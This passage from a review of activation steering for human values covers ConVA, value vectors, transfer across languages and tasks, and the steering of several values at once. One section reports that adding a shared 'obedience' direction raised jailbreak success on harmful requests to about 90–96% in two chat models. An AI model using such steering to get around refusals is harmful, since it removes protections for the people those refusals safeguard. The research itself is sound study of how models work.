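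They report no test with more than 100 pairs, so some vectors might still improve with more data. The achievement and power vectors probably would, at least in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where using only 80% of the pairs made steering clearly less successful. The set is also small for training a probe. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the probe is trained on 200 texts with 4,096 activations each, and many different boundaries would separate them perfectly. Its accuracy on texts outside the training set is therefore an important check.

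### The smallest sufficient push

Contrastive addition adds the same amount of the vector to every input, regardless of how much of the behaviour the model already shows. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation. The same amount may be too little for one question and enough to garble the answer to another.

ConVA instead calculates the smallest push that brings the probe's estimate up to a chosen level, P₀. Because v is w scaled to length one, moving the activations by εv raises the probe's total by ε‖w‖. The total has to reach logit(P₀), which is ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)), so the push is

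ε = (logit(P₀) − wᵀh − b) / ‖w‖

Suppose P₀ is 0.9, wᵀh + b is −1, and ‖w‖ is 2 (all invented numbers). The probe then estimates a 27% chance that the text expresses the value. Since logit(0.9) is about 2.2, the push is (2.2 + 1)/2, or about 1.6. If wᵀh + b were 2, the estimate would be 88% and a push of 0.1 would be enough. If wᵀh + b were 3, the estimate would already exceed 90% and ConVA would not change the activations.

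Even with this calculation, P₀ has to be tuned. For Llama-2-7b-chat, it ranges from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of questions for choosing these levels. *VISPA* (2026) applies the same method to 31 values. It takes P₀ from Jin and colleagues for Schwartz's ten and tunes it separately for the other 21, to balance fluency against how strongly the model expresses the value. Reaching P₀ guarantees only that the probe detects the value, not that the answer expresses it.

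### A gate for unrelated questions

The security probe would usually give a question about astronomy a low score, so the formula would produce a large push. To prevent this, ConVA has a gate, a separate small classifier that estimates whether the user's input relates to the value. If the gate's score is below a threshold, ConVA applies no push.

Jin and colleagues tested the gate on four subjects from the MMLU knowledge test: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics. Without steering, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 47.6% of questions correctly. Steering without the gate lowered this to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering with the gate gave 45.5%. The gate prevented about nine tenths of the loss by switching the steering off, so these results don't show how much ability the model loses on questions that do concern the value, when the gate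 leaves the steering on.

The thresholds also range from 0.6 for achievement to 0.007 for hedonism. The hedonism gate therefore opens at a very low score, and it may behave differently on questions unlike those in the tests.

### Which layers to steer

Jin and colleagues steer every layer in which the probe classifies more than 90% of its test texts correctly, except the last five. They steer the layers in order, from earliest to latest, so the activations that reach a later layer already reflect the earlier steering and may need little more. Steering several layers consistently worked better than steering one.

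They leave out the last five layers because steering there tended to make the text less fluent. They suggest that these layers still contain information about the value but mainly arrange the output words. This explanation is a guess, but the loss of fluency shows that a layer where a probe is accurate isn't always a good place to steer.

Other studies steer a single layer, usually near the middle. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat's 32 layers. The vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it at earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information. Han and colleagues chose layers 11 to 14 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the layer their search selected ranged from 0 to 27 depending on the value, which looks more like noise than a property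 of the values.

### How well ConVA works

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 100 test questions that set the value against something else. It then judged whether each answer favoured the value and, separately, whether the answer was grammatical. In Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA increased the share of answers that favoured the value by an average of 29.6% in relative terms (a rise from 50% to 65% would be 30%). For every value, at least 97% of the answers given with ConVA were grammatical.

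Three people also rated answers to 100 of these questions, ten per value. The table shows their average ratings. The prompt in the first row told the model that it had a high level of the value, and defined the term.

| Method | Answers that favoured the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 38% | nearly 100% |
| Contrastive addition | 49% | 86% |
| ConVA | 83% | nearly 100% |

The raters agreed closely, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's on 94% of answers. The difference between ConVA and contrastive addition is large, but Jin and colleagues chose ConVA's thresholds for each value and don't describe similar tuning for contrastive addition.

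ConVA also had the highest success rate for most values in eight other models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, with average relative gains from 13.8% to 98.5%. Power was harder to raise than other values, and the alternative methods also did poorly on it.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, SFT's success rate was on average 70.3% lower than ConVA's in relative terms. Jin and colleagues left SFT out of the tests on the other models, partly because it needed so much memory. But the SFT models learned from a different dataset, an existing collection based on Schwartz's theory, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform with the same texts. Nie and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they compared SFT with a simpler form of steering, so in both studies the researchers' own method did better.

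The test questions also have a weakness. The paper gives one example from each of the ten kinds of achievement question, and in all ten, "yes" favours achievement. One asks whether to prioritise high performance at work "even if it means neglecting my physical and mental health". If the full set is similar, a vector that made the model more agreeable or more decisive would also raise the success rate, especially since the unmodified model often lists pros and cons without choosing. Also asking each question in reverse would separate these effects.

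Jin and colleagues also told Llama-2-7b-chat to play someone who violates the target value, then applied ConVA. ConVA succeeded about as often as it did without this prompt, and slightly more often when the prompt supported the value. The formula helps explain this result. If the opposing prompt lowered the total in the earlier example from −1 to −5, the push would grow from 1.6 to 3.6, whereas contrastive addition would still add the same amount.

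### Vectors with and without a value prompt

ConVA builds its vectors from short texts that GPT-4o wrote about other people's choices. Han and colleagues instead used a model's own answers to real user queries. The model answered each query twice, first without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and then with one instructing it to prioritise the target value. GPT-4o-mini labelled which answers expressed the value. For each of the two sets of answers, the researchers averaged the activations of those that expressed the value and subtracted the average for those that didn't. The set without a system prompt gave the intrinsic value vector, and the set with one gave the prompted value vector.

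They averaged over all the tokens in an answer. Vectors from only its first, middle or last five tokens were weaker, and in Llama-3.1-8B the intrinsic vectors built from five tokens lowered the target value.

These answers are not paired by setting, so the vector can pick up context as well as the value. In one example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is about getting a higher salary, and the one that doesn't is about how to stop judging oneself by productivity. Han and colleagues found that intrinsic vectors promote a wider range of words than prompted ones and produce more varied answers when used for steering, which they see as a broader way of expressing values. But once they removed the overlap with the prompted vector, the words that the intrinsic vector for tradition promoted most included "famous", "tourist" and "romantic", which suggests that travel questions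 had influenced the vector.

To find out what the two kinds have in common, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lies along the other. For vectors u and v, what remains of u is

u − (uᵀv / vᵀv) v

They then steered with both the full vectors and the remainders. The table shows how much the target value rose in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in English, averaged over the ten values.

| Vector | Survey ratings (1 to 6) | Free-form answers (0 to 10) |
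|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

On the survey, removing the overlap takes away most of the intrinsic vector's effect but only about half of the prompted vector's. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vector contains something extra that makes it better at steering. In free-form answers, however, what remains of each vector has almost the same effect, so the extra part seems to help mainly with choosing a rating.

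The shared part seems to carry meaning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared directions for the ten values fit the four groups of Schwartz's circle better than random directions did (0.71 against 0.56, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit to the order of the ten individual values was much weaker, though still better than with shuffled value labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared directions scored 0.25 on this finer test, against 0.17 with shuffled labels, but random directions also scored 0.25.

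### Why prompted vectors also affect obedience

Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, even though they came from values as different as power and benevolence. Their shared component therefore can't be any particular value. Han and colleagues averaged the differences and tested whether the result represents compliance with instructions.

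The clearest evidence comes from tests with harmful requests. Each request was combined with nine system prompts that urged the model to comply, and an attack counted as successful if at least one of them worked. Adding the average direction raised the success rate on one standard set of requests from 13.3% to about 96% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27% to 89% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

They suggest that post-training creates this tendency by rewarding models for following instructions closely. But the direction also affected the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, which had not had that training. The model complied with 89% of harmful requests without steering, 97% with the direction added, and about 57% with a large multiple of it subtracted.

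Another possible explanation is that the prompted vectors capture obedience along with the value, just as the unpaired security texts captured computers along with security. Han and colleagues built each prompted vector from answers by a model that had been told to prioritise the value. The answers that expressed the value were therefore also the ones that followed the instruction, so the difference between them and the other answers would reflect both.

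With harmless instructions, the effect was much smaller. In one test, the models translated English sentences into Spanish or French. The sentences didn't specify a person's gender, and the models were instructed to make the person a man or a woman. At the higher of two steering strengths, the share of translations with the requested gender rose from 40% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 46% to 52% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the lower strength, the share hardly changed.

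On strict formal instructions, such as including certain keywords or writing in a particular format, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved slightly, from 28.5% to 30.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 30.3% to 14.6%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 20.9% to 9.6%. Han and colleagues conclude that the direction can bring out behaviour a model is already capable of but can't add new skills. The two declines suggest that it can also stop a model from following instructions it would otherwise have followed. It seems to make models more likely to do what they would normally refuse, but not better at following instructions in general. Building the vector from answers given without a value prompt avoids this effect, though the steering is somewhat weaker.

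## Whether a value vector works on inputs it was not built from

A value vector can raise a model's average score and still push many individual answers the wrong way. Activation steering usually adds the same vector to every input, but the later layers don't respond to it in the same way each time. For a small push, the change in the answer to input i is roughly

change ≈ α · gᵢᵀv

where gᵢ records how strongly that answer depends on each activation. Suppose v is (1, 1), half the inputs have g = (3, 0) and the other half have g = (0, −1) (invented numbers). With α at 1, the answers move by +3 and −1. The average is +1, which looks like a success, although half of the answers moved away from the value.

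### Measuring each question separately

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or goals, with Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat. None of the sets was written for Schwartz's values, though those on seeking power and wealth come close.

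Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. For each question, Tan and colleagues subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to those seven points. If the line rises from −1 to 2 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and they call such an input anti-steerable.

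Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Sometimes the slopes formed two clusters, one below zero. A poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures, because repeating the search on the worst sets nearly always gave the same layer.

The answer format explains some of the variation in steerability. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer, but models were still often easier to steer towards that answer when it had a particular letter, which differed between behaviours. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These biases affect how far steering moves the answer, so they are separate from any preference for a letter that the model had before steering. Balancing the training data did not remove them. Format accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but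 most of it remained unexplained in others.

Tan and colleagues built vectors under one prompt and used them under another, for example after adding "You believe you are being watched by humans." Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering effects were smaller on average under the new prompt, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, although this relationship was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is a drawback because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

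### Predicting which vectors will fail

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs in the training data that steering would be unreliable. The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and 36 of these question sets, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions overall, with the share in individual sets ranging from 3% to 50%.

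Two properties of the training activations predicted whether steering would succeed. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. It was also more successful when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector. Both properties are easy to check before steering a model.

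High agreement between training pairs does not guarantee reliable steering, however. Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some of which included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that prompts with instructions produced much higher agreement, and that ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others, and 29% to 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. A likely reason is that the pairs agreed partly because they all contained the same contrast between two instructions. Han and colleagues' vectors, built with value prompts, also captured obedience and may have had the same problem.

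The thesis also gives evidence on how many pairs a vector needs. With the usual prompts, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with vectors from 500 pairs in most sets, and 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. The 100 pairs per value that Jin and colleagues used are therefore probably almost enough for a stable average, at least if values resemble these behaviours. But even a stable vector can steer unreliably, since about half of the inputs moved the wrong way for the six behaviours that were hardest to steer.

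These predictors may not hold more widely. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas, 2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, and found that separation did not predict success. Results depended heavily on the type of behaviour, and stronger steering increased the expression of a trait only up to a point, then reduced it. Braun and colleagues' result is narrower, because they tested one model on multiple-choice questions. A low agreement score still seems a good reason to distrust a vector, but high separation is only weak evidence that it will work.

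A third approach is to test whether the model's own output step can decode the concept from earlier layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations at every earlier layer and scored each layer by how often the correct word ranked first. Across 24 concepts and five models of up to 8 billion parameters, a concept's best score predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Continents scored about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77 in Llama-8B. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering had little effect on them.

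Billa's method can also show why steering fails on a concept that the model represents. A small neural network could recover every correct answer to geography questions from Gemma-2-2B's activations, but the model's own output step recovered at most 28%. Adding an average difference works badly in such cases because it doesn't push the output towards the right words. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect for factual concepts in this model.

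These concepts all have one-word answers, unlike advice about a loan. The prediction also failed (correlation of 0.18) when Billa compared five families of questions with different formats, and worked only when every concept had the same format. It is not yet known whether the method can pick out steerable values.

### Other models and other methods

The largest comparison across models is *Steering off Course* by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025). They tested three steering methods on up to 36 models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that many models did not improve, while some got worse. The methods were DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task. None of these is a value vector, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that a method that works in two or three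 models will work in another.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports more favourable results for function vectors. On 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals, steering lowered average accuracy in at most 1% of cases across six models. But this study used the best layer and strength for each task, and an average can hide individual questions that steering made worse. Steering also worked best on tasks that the model could already do fairly well.

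Steering also needs to be compared with prompting, which is much easier to do. A prompt changes the activations by different amounts at different tokens, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) therefore trained a small model to imitate prompting by choosing a separate steering strength for each token. This method did better than existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on persona tests and on AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting was still better on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows detailed instructions.

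### New wording, new language, new task

Transfer for a value vector can mean at least three things: working on the same kind of question with new wording or a different surrounding prompt, working in another language, or working on a different task, such as writing an email instead of choosing between two actions. Success with new wording is weak evidence that the vector will work on a new task, because the answer format and everything else the vector picked up from its training texts may stay the same when only the wording changes.

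New wording is the easiest of these to test and the most thoroughly tested for values. ConVA raised the target value on questions that differed from its training texts, and Dang and colleagues built vectors that shifted choices in dilemmas they had not used to build them. None of these results shows how many individual answers moved the wrong way. That would be easy to find out by putting the same choice to a model at different steering strengths and comparing the probabilities of the options, as *BACH-V* (2026) does. Those probabilities are enough to calculate a slope for each question, which shows the direction its answer moves as steering gets stronger.

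A vector's effect can change a lot when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for writing traits to new tasks, including summaries and emails. Second-person narration and header-based structure transferred poorly in both models tested, while a tweet-like style became much stronger than in the original setting. A steering strength tuned on one task can therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

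The task a vector is applied to may matter more than the data it was built from. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge hints inserted into a question. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors from every training set worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and one vector transferred well although it pointed in a different direction from the others. When a vector fails on a new task, the reason may therefore be that the task is hard to steer rather than that the vector is bad.

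### From Chinese to other languages

*Same Values, Different Languages?* by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) is the most direct test of whether a value vector works in a new language. The researchers used 12 "Chinese Social Values", the core socialist values that the Chinese Communist Party promotes, which include harmony, patriotism, equality and the rule of law. They took topics from *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and a language model wrote dilemmas about them. Each dilemma has two possible actions, one that upholds the value and one that gives it up for something else, often personal gain. Two trained students reviewed 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. Translation into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish brought the total to 86,400.

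Unsteered models sometimes gave different answers in different languages. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow holiday resorts that could damage the landscape. On a scale from 0 to 4, Mistral-7B rated how much it would favour the development as 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

Xu and colleagues built the vectors from 12,000 dilemmas set aside for this purpose, about 1,000 per value, which is ten times as many pairs as ConVA used. Each vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of action, scaled to length one. They steered only the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart. In a test on Qwen3-8B, steering these layers raised the score by 1.62 points, steering a random half raised it by 0.48, and steering every layer lowered it by 4.99. Choosing layers by raw distance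 may be a weakness, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer and this could favour late layers, which ConVA deliberately leaves alone.

The table shows how strongly each model endorsed the actions that uphold the values, averaged over all 12, and how much steering added. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, but the scores appear to be on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
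|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Every average change is positive, and the largest ones are mostly where a model started low. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two actions, steering raised the share of choices that upheld the values by 5.6 points in Chinese and 9.3 in Japanese. The effect varied widely between values. In Japanese, the share rose by 29.2 points for the rule of law and 7.7 for democracy, while in Chinese it fell slightly for freedom.

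To test transfer between languages, Xu and colleagues took vectors built only from the Chinese dilemmas and used them in five other languages, including French and Vietnamese, for which they had new translations made by hand. Scores rose in all five, which suggests that the models represent at least part of what the vectors capture in a way that doesn't depend on the language. Because the translated dilemmas keep the same situations and question format, the test isolates the effect of changing the language, but it doesn't show whether the vectors work on new situations or formats.

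It is less certain that the vectors capture 12 separate values. The action that upholds the value seems to be option A throughout, and in the rating test the model sees only that option. As with ConVA's test questions, the scores could therefore rise because the model has become more agreeable or more inclined to answer A. The vectors might also share a general direction for unselfishness, because the rejected action is often selfish. Steering with the patriotism vector and then testing honesty would help show whether the vectors are separate.

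Two tests with other formats make the agreeableness explanation less likely. On 371 open-ended questions from FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark, steering made answers less harmful in all four categories that Xu and colleagues matched to the values they studied, with the largest improvement in legality. On 2,505 cases from ValuePrism, an English dataset about values, accuracy rose for five of seven values and fell slightly for democracy. Both tests use a new task, but a less harmful answer doesn't necessarily give more weight to harmony.

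The losses on knowledge tests were small. Qwen3-8B lost 0.28 points on science and technology questions and 0.49 on the humanities, and gained 0.04 on other subjects. Like ConVA, the method has a gate that switches steering off for unrelated inputs, which probably explains much of why the losses were small. But the gate opens only if the activations already point somewhat towards the value, so it might stay shut for texts that lean strongly against the value, even though those are the texts people would most want to steer.

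### From one set of moral choices to another

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, built a vector from prompts that mention a person's past conduct. In their prompts, a model has to act as a character, such as Alex. The prompt mentions one thing Alex did last week and then presents an unrelated decision. In one case, a utility company has mistakenly credited Alex with €30, and Alex can return all of it, half or nothing. The vector is the average difference in activations between prompts that mention a good deed and prompts that mention something neutral, such as having an opinion. The vector doesn't match any single Schwartz value, though the decisions concern helpfulness, fairness, honesty and responsibility.

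La Cava and Tagarelli's design avoids several problems described above. They rotated the answer labels so that each action appeared under each letter, and averaged the results. They chose the layer on separate examples and accepted a vector only if at least two thirds of those examples shifted in the intended direction. They also scaled the push to 10% of the typical size of each model's activations, so that its strength is comparable across the eight models, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters.

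La Cava and Tagarelli then steered the models on prompts with a neutral history. Adding the vector made the most moral choice more likely, by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it made that choice less likely, by up to 16.4. The effect was significant in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and direction. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the probability of choosing to hold a friend's place in a queue for the full 30 minutes was 30.3% without steering, 99.5% with the vector added and 0.9% with it subtracted. When they left one of the four subjects out of the vector's training data and tested on that subject, steering still worked in both directions in seven of the eight models.

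Transfer varied more on Moral Stories, an independent dataset with two possible actions per situation. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the moral action across 200 situations.

| Model | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.6 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B | +5.0 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | −6.4 |
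| OLMo 2 1B | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +1.7 | −2.1 |
| Ministral 8B | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.5 (not significant) | −2.1 |

In five models, adding the vector and subtracting it both had the intended effect, but in several of them subtracting it had a much larger effect. A ceiling probably explains much of this difference, since a probability already close to 100% has little room to rise. La Cava and Tagarelli also report log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can still rise a lot near that ceiling. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point but adds 2.3 to the log odds. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector raised the log odds by 4.6 but the probability by only 0.8 points, so the model must have been choosing the moral action almost every time already. The ceiling can't explain the result for OLMo 2 1B, where adding and subtracting the vector each had the opposite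 of the intended effect, although the vector had worked on the original decisions.

As a control, La Cava and Tagarelli built a second vector in the same way from pleasant events with no moral content. On the original decisions, the moral vector had a larger effect on probabilities in 14 of 16 combinations, so its effect does not come only from pleasantness. Steering with the moral vector lowered scores on six standard ability tests by an average of 0.92%, and random vectors of the same size lowered them by 0.95%. The small loss therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction. They did not test random vectors on the moral decisions, so how an arbitrary push would affect those is unknown.

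Together with the FLAMES and ValuePrism results, this is fair evidence that vectors for values or morality can carry over to a new task. These vectors were built from concrete decisions or deeds, whereas those of Nie and colleagues were built from survey statements and barely transferred. That may be why these transferred better, but the successful studies also used more data and searched more carefully for the right layers.

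### Agent tasks

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a shop, comparing products and placing an order. Steering acts on every step, and each step changes the input to the next. If steering backfired on a third of inputs, as it did for Braun and colleagues, it would push about ten steps of a thirty-step task in the wrong direction.

Steering can work in agents. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that it improved results for three models in a grid world and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, although it did not consistently reduce the number of invalid actions. The vectors appear to represent how promising an action is for the task, which is "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, not a value such as security or benevolence. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) directly examines how steering carries over from chat to agents. It warns against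 summarizing this as a single ratio of effects, because needing twice the strength in an agent is a different problem from having a largest possible effect that is half as big.

There seems to be no comparable test for vectors that represent human values. Nie and colleagues' text games come closest, but their results are for fine-tuned models. A simple test of a security vector would be to give a shopping agent a budget and count how often it pays extra for a refundable ticket or a longer warranty, with and without the vector. If the model with the vector recommends caution in conversation but still buys the cheapest non-refundable option, the vector has changed only the model's advice.

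## Steering several values at once and combining steering with prompts

Requests for advice often involve several values at once. In one scenario from Poole and Jahanbakhsh, someone is offered a paid six-month residency to make a series about street vendors, with no boss and a free choice of cities. They also organise medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and take the late feeding shift for their sister's newborn twins. Self-direction and achievement favour leaving, and benevolence favours staying. A vector for one of these values can push the advice towards leaving or staying, but it contains no information about how much each value matters to this person.

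To estimate how common such conflicts are, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model sort 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those (25%) involved central values from different groups on the Schwartz circle. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

Workplace questions can involve even more values. Mittal and colleagues used scenarios tagged with organisational values from a set of 21, such as privacy, teamwork and innovation, averaging about four per scenario. Their models were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models complied with 87% to 88% of individual values, but with every relevant value in only 61% to 64% of scenarios. This is roughly in line with the 57% expected if a model had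 an independent 87% chance of complying with each of four values.

### Why adding vectors is difficult

Adding two value vectors together can steer a model towards both values, but vectors for different values often overlap. Suppose the vectors for achievement and power each have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Adding the achievement vector moves the activations by 1 along its own direction and by 0.8 along the power direction, so steering towards achievement alone could also produce most of the effect of steering towards power. Steering harder doesn't help, because both movements grow in proportion.

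Pan and colleagues correct for the overlap by adding the vectors in the amounts G⁻¹w instead of w, where w lists how much of each value the user wants and G is the matrix of overlaps between the vectors. In the example, a request for the first value alone becomes 2.78 times the first vector minus 2.22 times the second. This moves the activations by 1 along the first direction and by 0 along the second.

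Although the geometry is exact, the effect on the model's answers is less precise. In Pan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one of four values as the target, answers steered by plain addition emphasized the target value more than unsteered answers did in 55.2% of comparisons, and the other values more in 49.4%. With the correction, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The gap grew from about 6 points to 14, mostly because the answers emphasized the other values less. That suits a user who wants one value at the expense of the rest, but it doesn't show that the method can raise several values together.

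The correction also becomes fragile when vectors are nearly identical. At a cosine of 0.94, the amounts in the example would be 8.6 and −8.1. These two large pushes mostly cancel, leaving a magnified version of the small difference between the vectors, much of which could be noise.

*VISPA* writes six drafts, each steered towards a different value, and can have another model merge them into an answer that presents several views. It keeps the vectors separate on the grounds that combining them in one answer makes the text unstable and dilutes each value. On a health benchmark, the merged answers covered more of the relevant values than answers based on persona prompts for five of the seven merging models. Persona prompts did better with the other two, both Qwen2.5 models. This approach suits an overview of a controversy better than a single recommendation about a residency.

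### Nearly the same vector for 21 values

Mittal and colleagues first built vectors from ordinary contrasts. For each training scenario, the model wrote one answer under a prompt to uphold all the relevant values and one under a prompt to disregard them all. The vector for a value was the average difference in activations between the two answers, taken over the scenarios that involved that value. The 21 vectors were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. This is because a scenario about both privacy and integrity, for example, can supply the same pair of answers to both vectors, so each vector mostly captures the general difference between upholding values and violating them.

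Their alternative is value-isolating activation steering, or VIAS. The model again answers each scenario twice, but one prompt lists all the relevant values and the other omits one, such as innovation. A pair counts only if a judge finds that the first answer complies with the omitted value and the second does not. Both answers must also comply with at least half of the remaining values. Of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 passed for Qwen, 803 for Mistral and 753 for Phi.

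The table shows how far this separated the vectors. The overlap is the average absolute cosine between pairs of vectors, because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. The effective number of directions would be 21 if all the vectors were perpendicular and 1 if they were identical.

| Model | Overlap, ordinary contrasts | Overlap, VIAS | Effective directions, ordinary contrasts | Effective directions, VIAS |
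|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 16.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The vectors became much more distinct in Qwen and Mistral, though not fully separate. The change was considerably smaller in Phi. Some of the apparent separation in Qwen and Mistral may be due to noise. Qwen's 384 pairs come to about 18 per value, and an average over so few pairs is very noisy. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so noisy vectors will look separate whether or not they represent separate values. Building two vectors for the same value from different halves of the pairs would show how much of the separation is real.

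### Separate vectors did not give separate control

Mittal and colleagues then used 16 scenarios per value to test whether steering changed the target value more than the others. They divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the change in the other values, counting changes in either direction. A ratio above 1 means the target value moved in the right direction by more than the other values moved on average.

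No model came close. Qwen's ratio was −0.53, so compliance with the target value fell by about half as much as the other values typically changed. Mistral's ratio was −0.14, a much smaller relative fall. Phi's ratio was 0.45, so compliance with the target rose, but by less than half as much as the other values typically changed. Phi had the most overlapping vectors and still got the best result, which suggests that overlap was not the main obstacle.

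Noise makes these ratios look somewhat worse than they should. Random ups and downs partly cancel in the target's average change, but they all add to the average size of the other changes. A ratio slightly below 1 would therefore be weak evidence of poor control, but the two negative ratios are harder to attribute to noise.

The best VIAS results come from a single vector, the average over all the retained pairs, so they don't depend on controlling values separately. Mittal and colleagues added this vector in every scenario, regardless of the values involved. They also tried combining only the vectors for the values relevant to each scenario. Compared with combining the vectors for all 21 values in the same way, this lowered compliance by 1 to 2 points in Qwen and Phi and raised it by 2 points in Mistral.

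### Prompts, vectors and LoRA in the workplace

The table shows the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which a model complied with every relevant value. The prompt listed the values and asked the model to uphold them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Prompt | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| VIAS steering | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
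| LoRA fine-tuning | 63.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Prompt and ordinary vector | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| Prompt and VIAS steering | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

Prompting beat steering in Qwen and Mistral, and combining the two did best in all three models. But the gains over prompting alone were not significant in Qwen (p = 0.108) or Mistral (p = 0.054). In Phi, the combination beat prompting alone by a significant 12 points. Little of that gain came from undoing the prompt's slight harm, because the combination also beat the unmodified model by 11 points. The gain depended on steering at layer 16, since the same method didn't help at layer 27.

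The reported scores are also the highest from a search over steering strengths, while the prompt had no such setting to tune. This favours steering and makes the small gains in Qwen and Mistral more doubtful. At a somewhat higher strength, a second judge scored Qwen lower with steering and the prompt combined than with the prompt alone.

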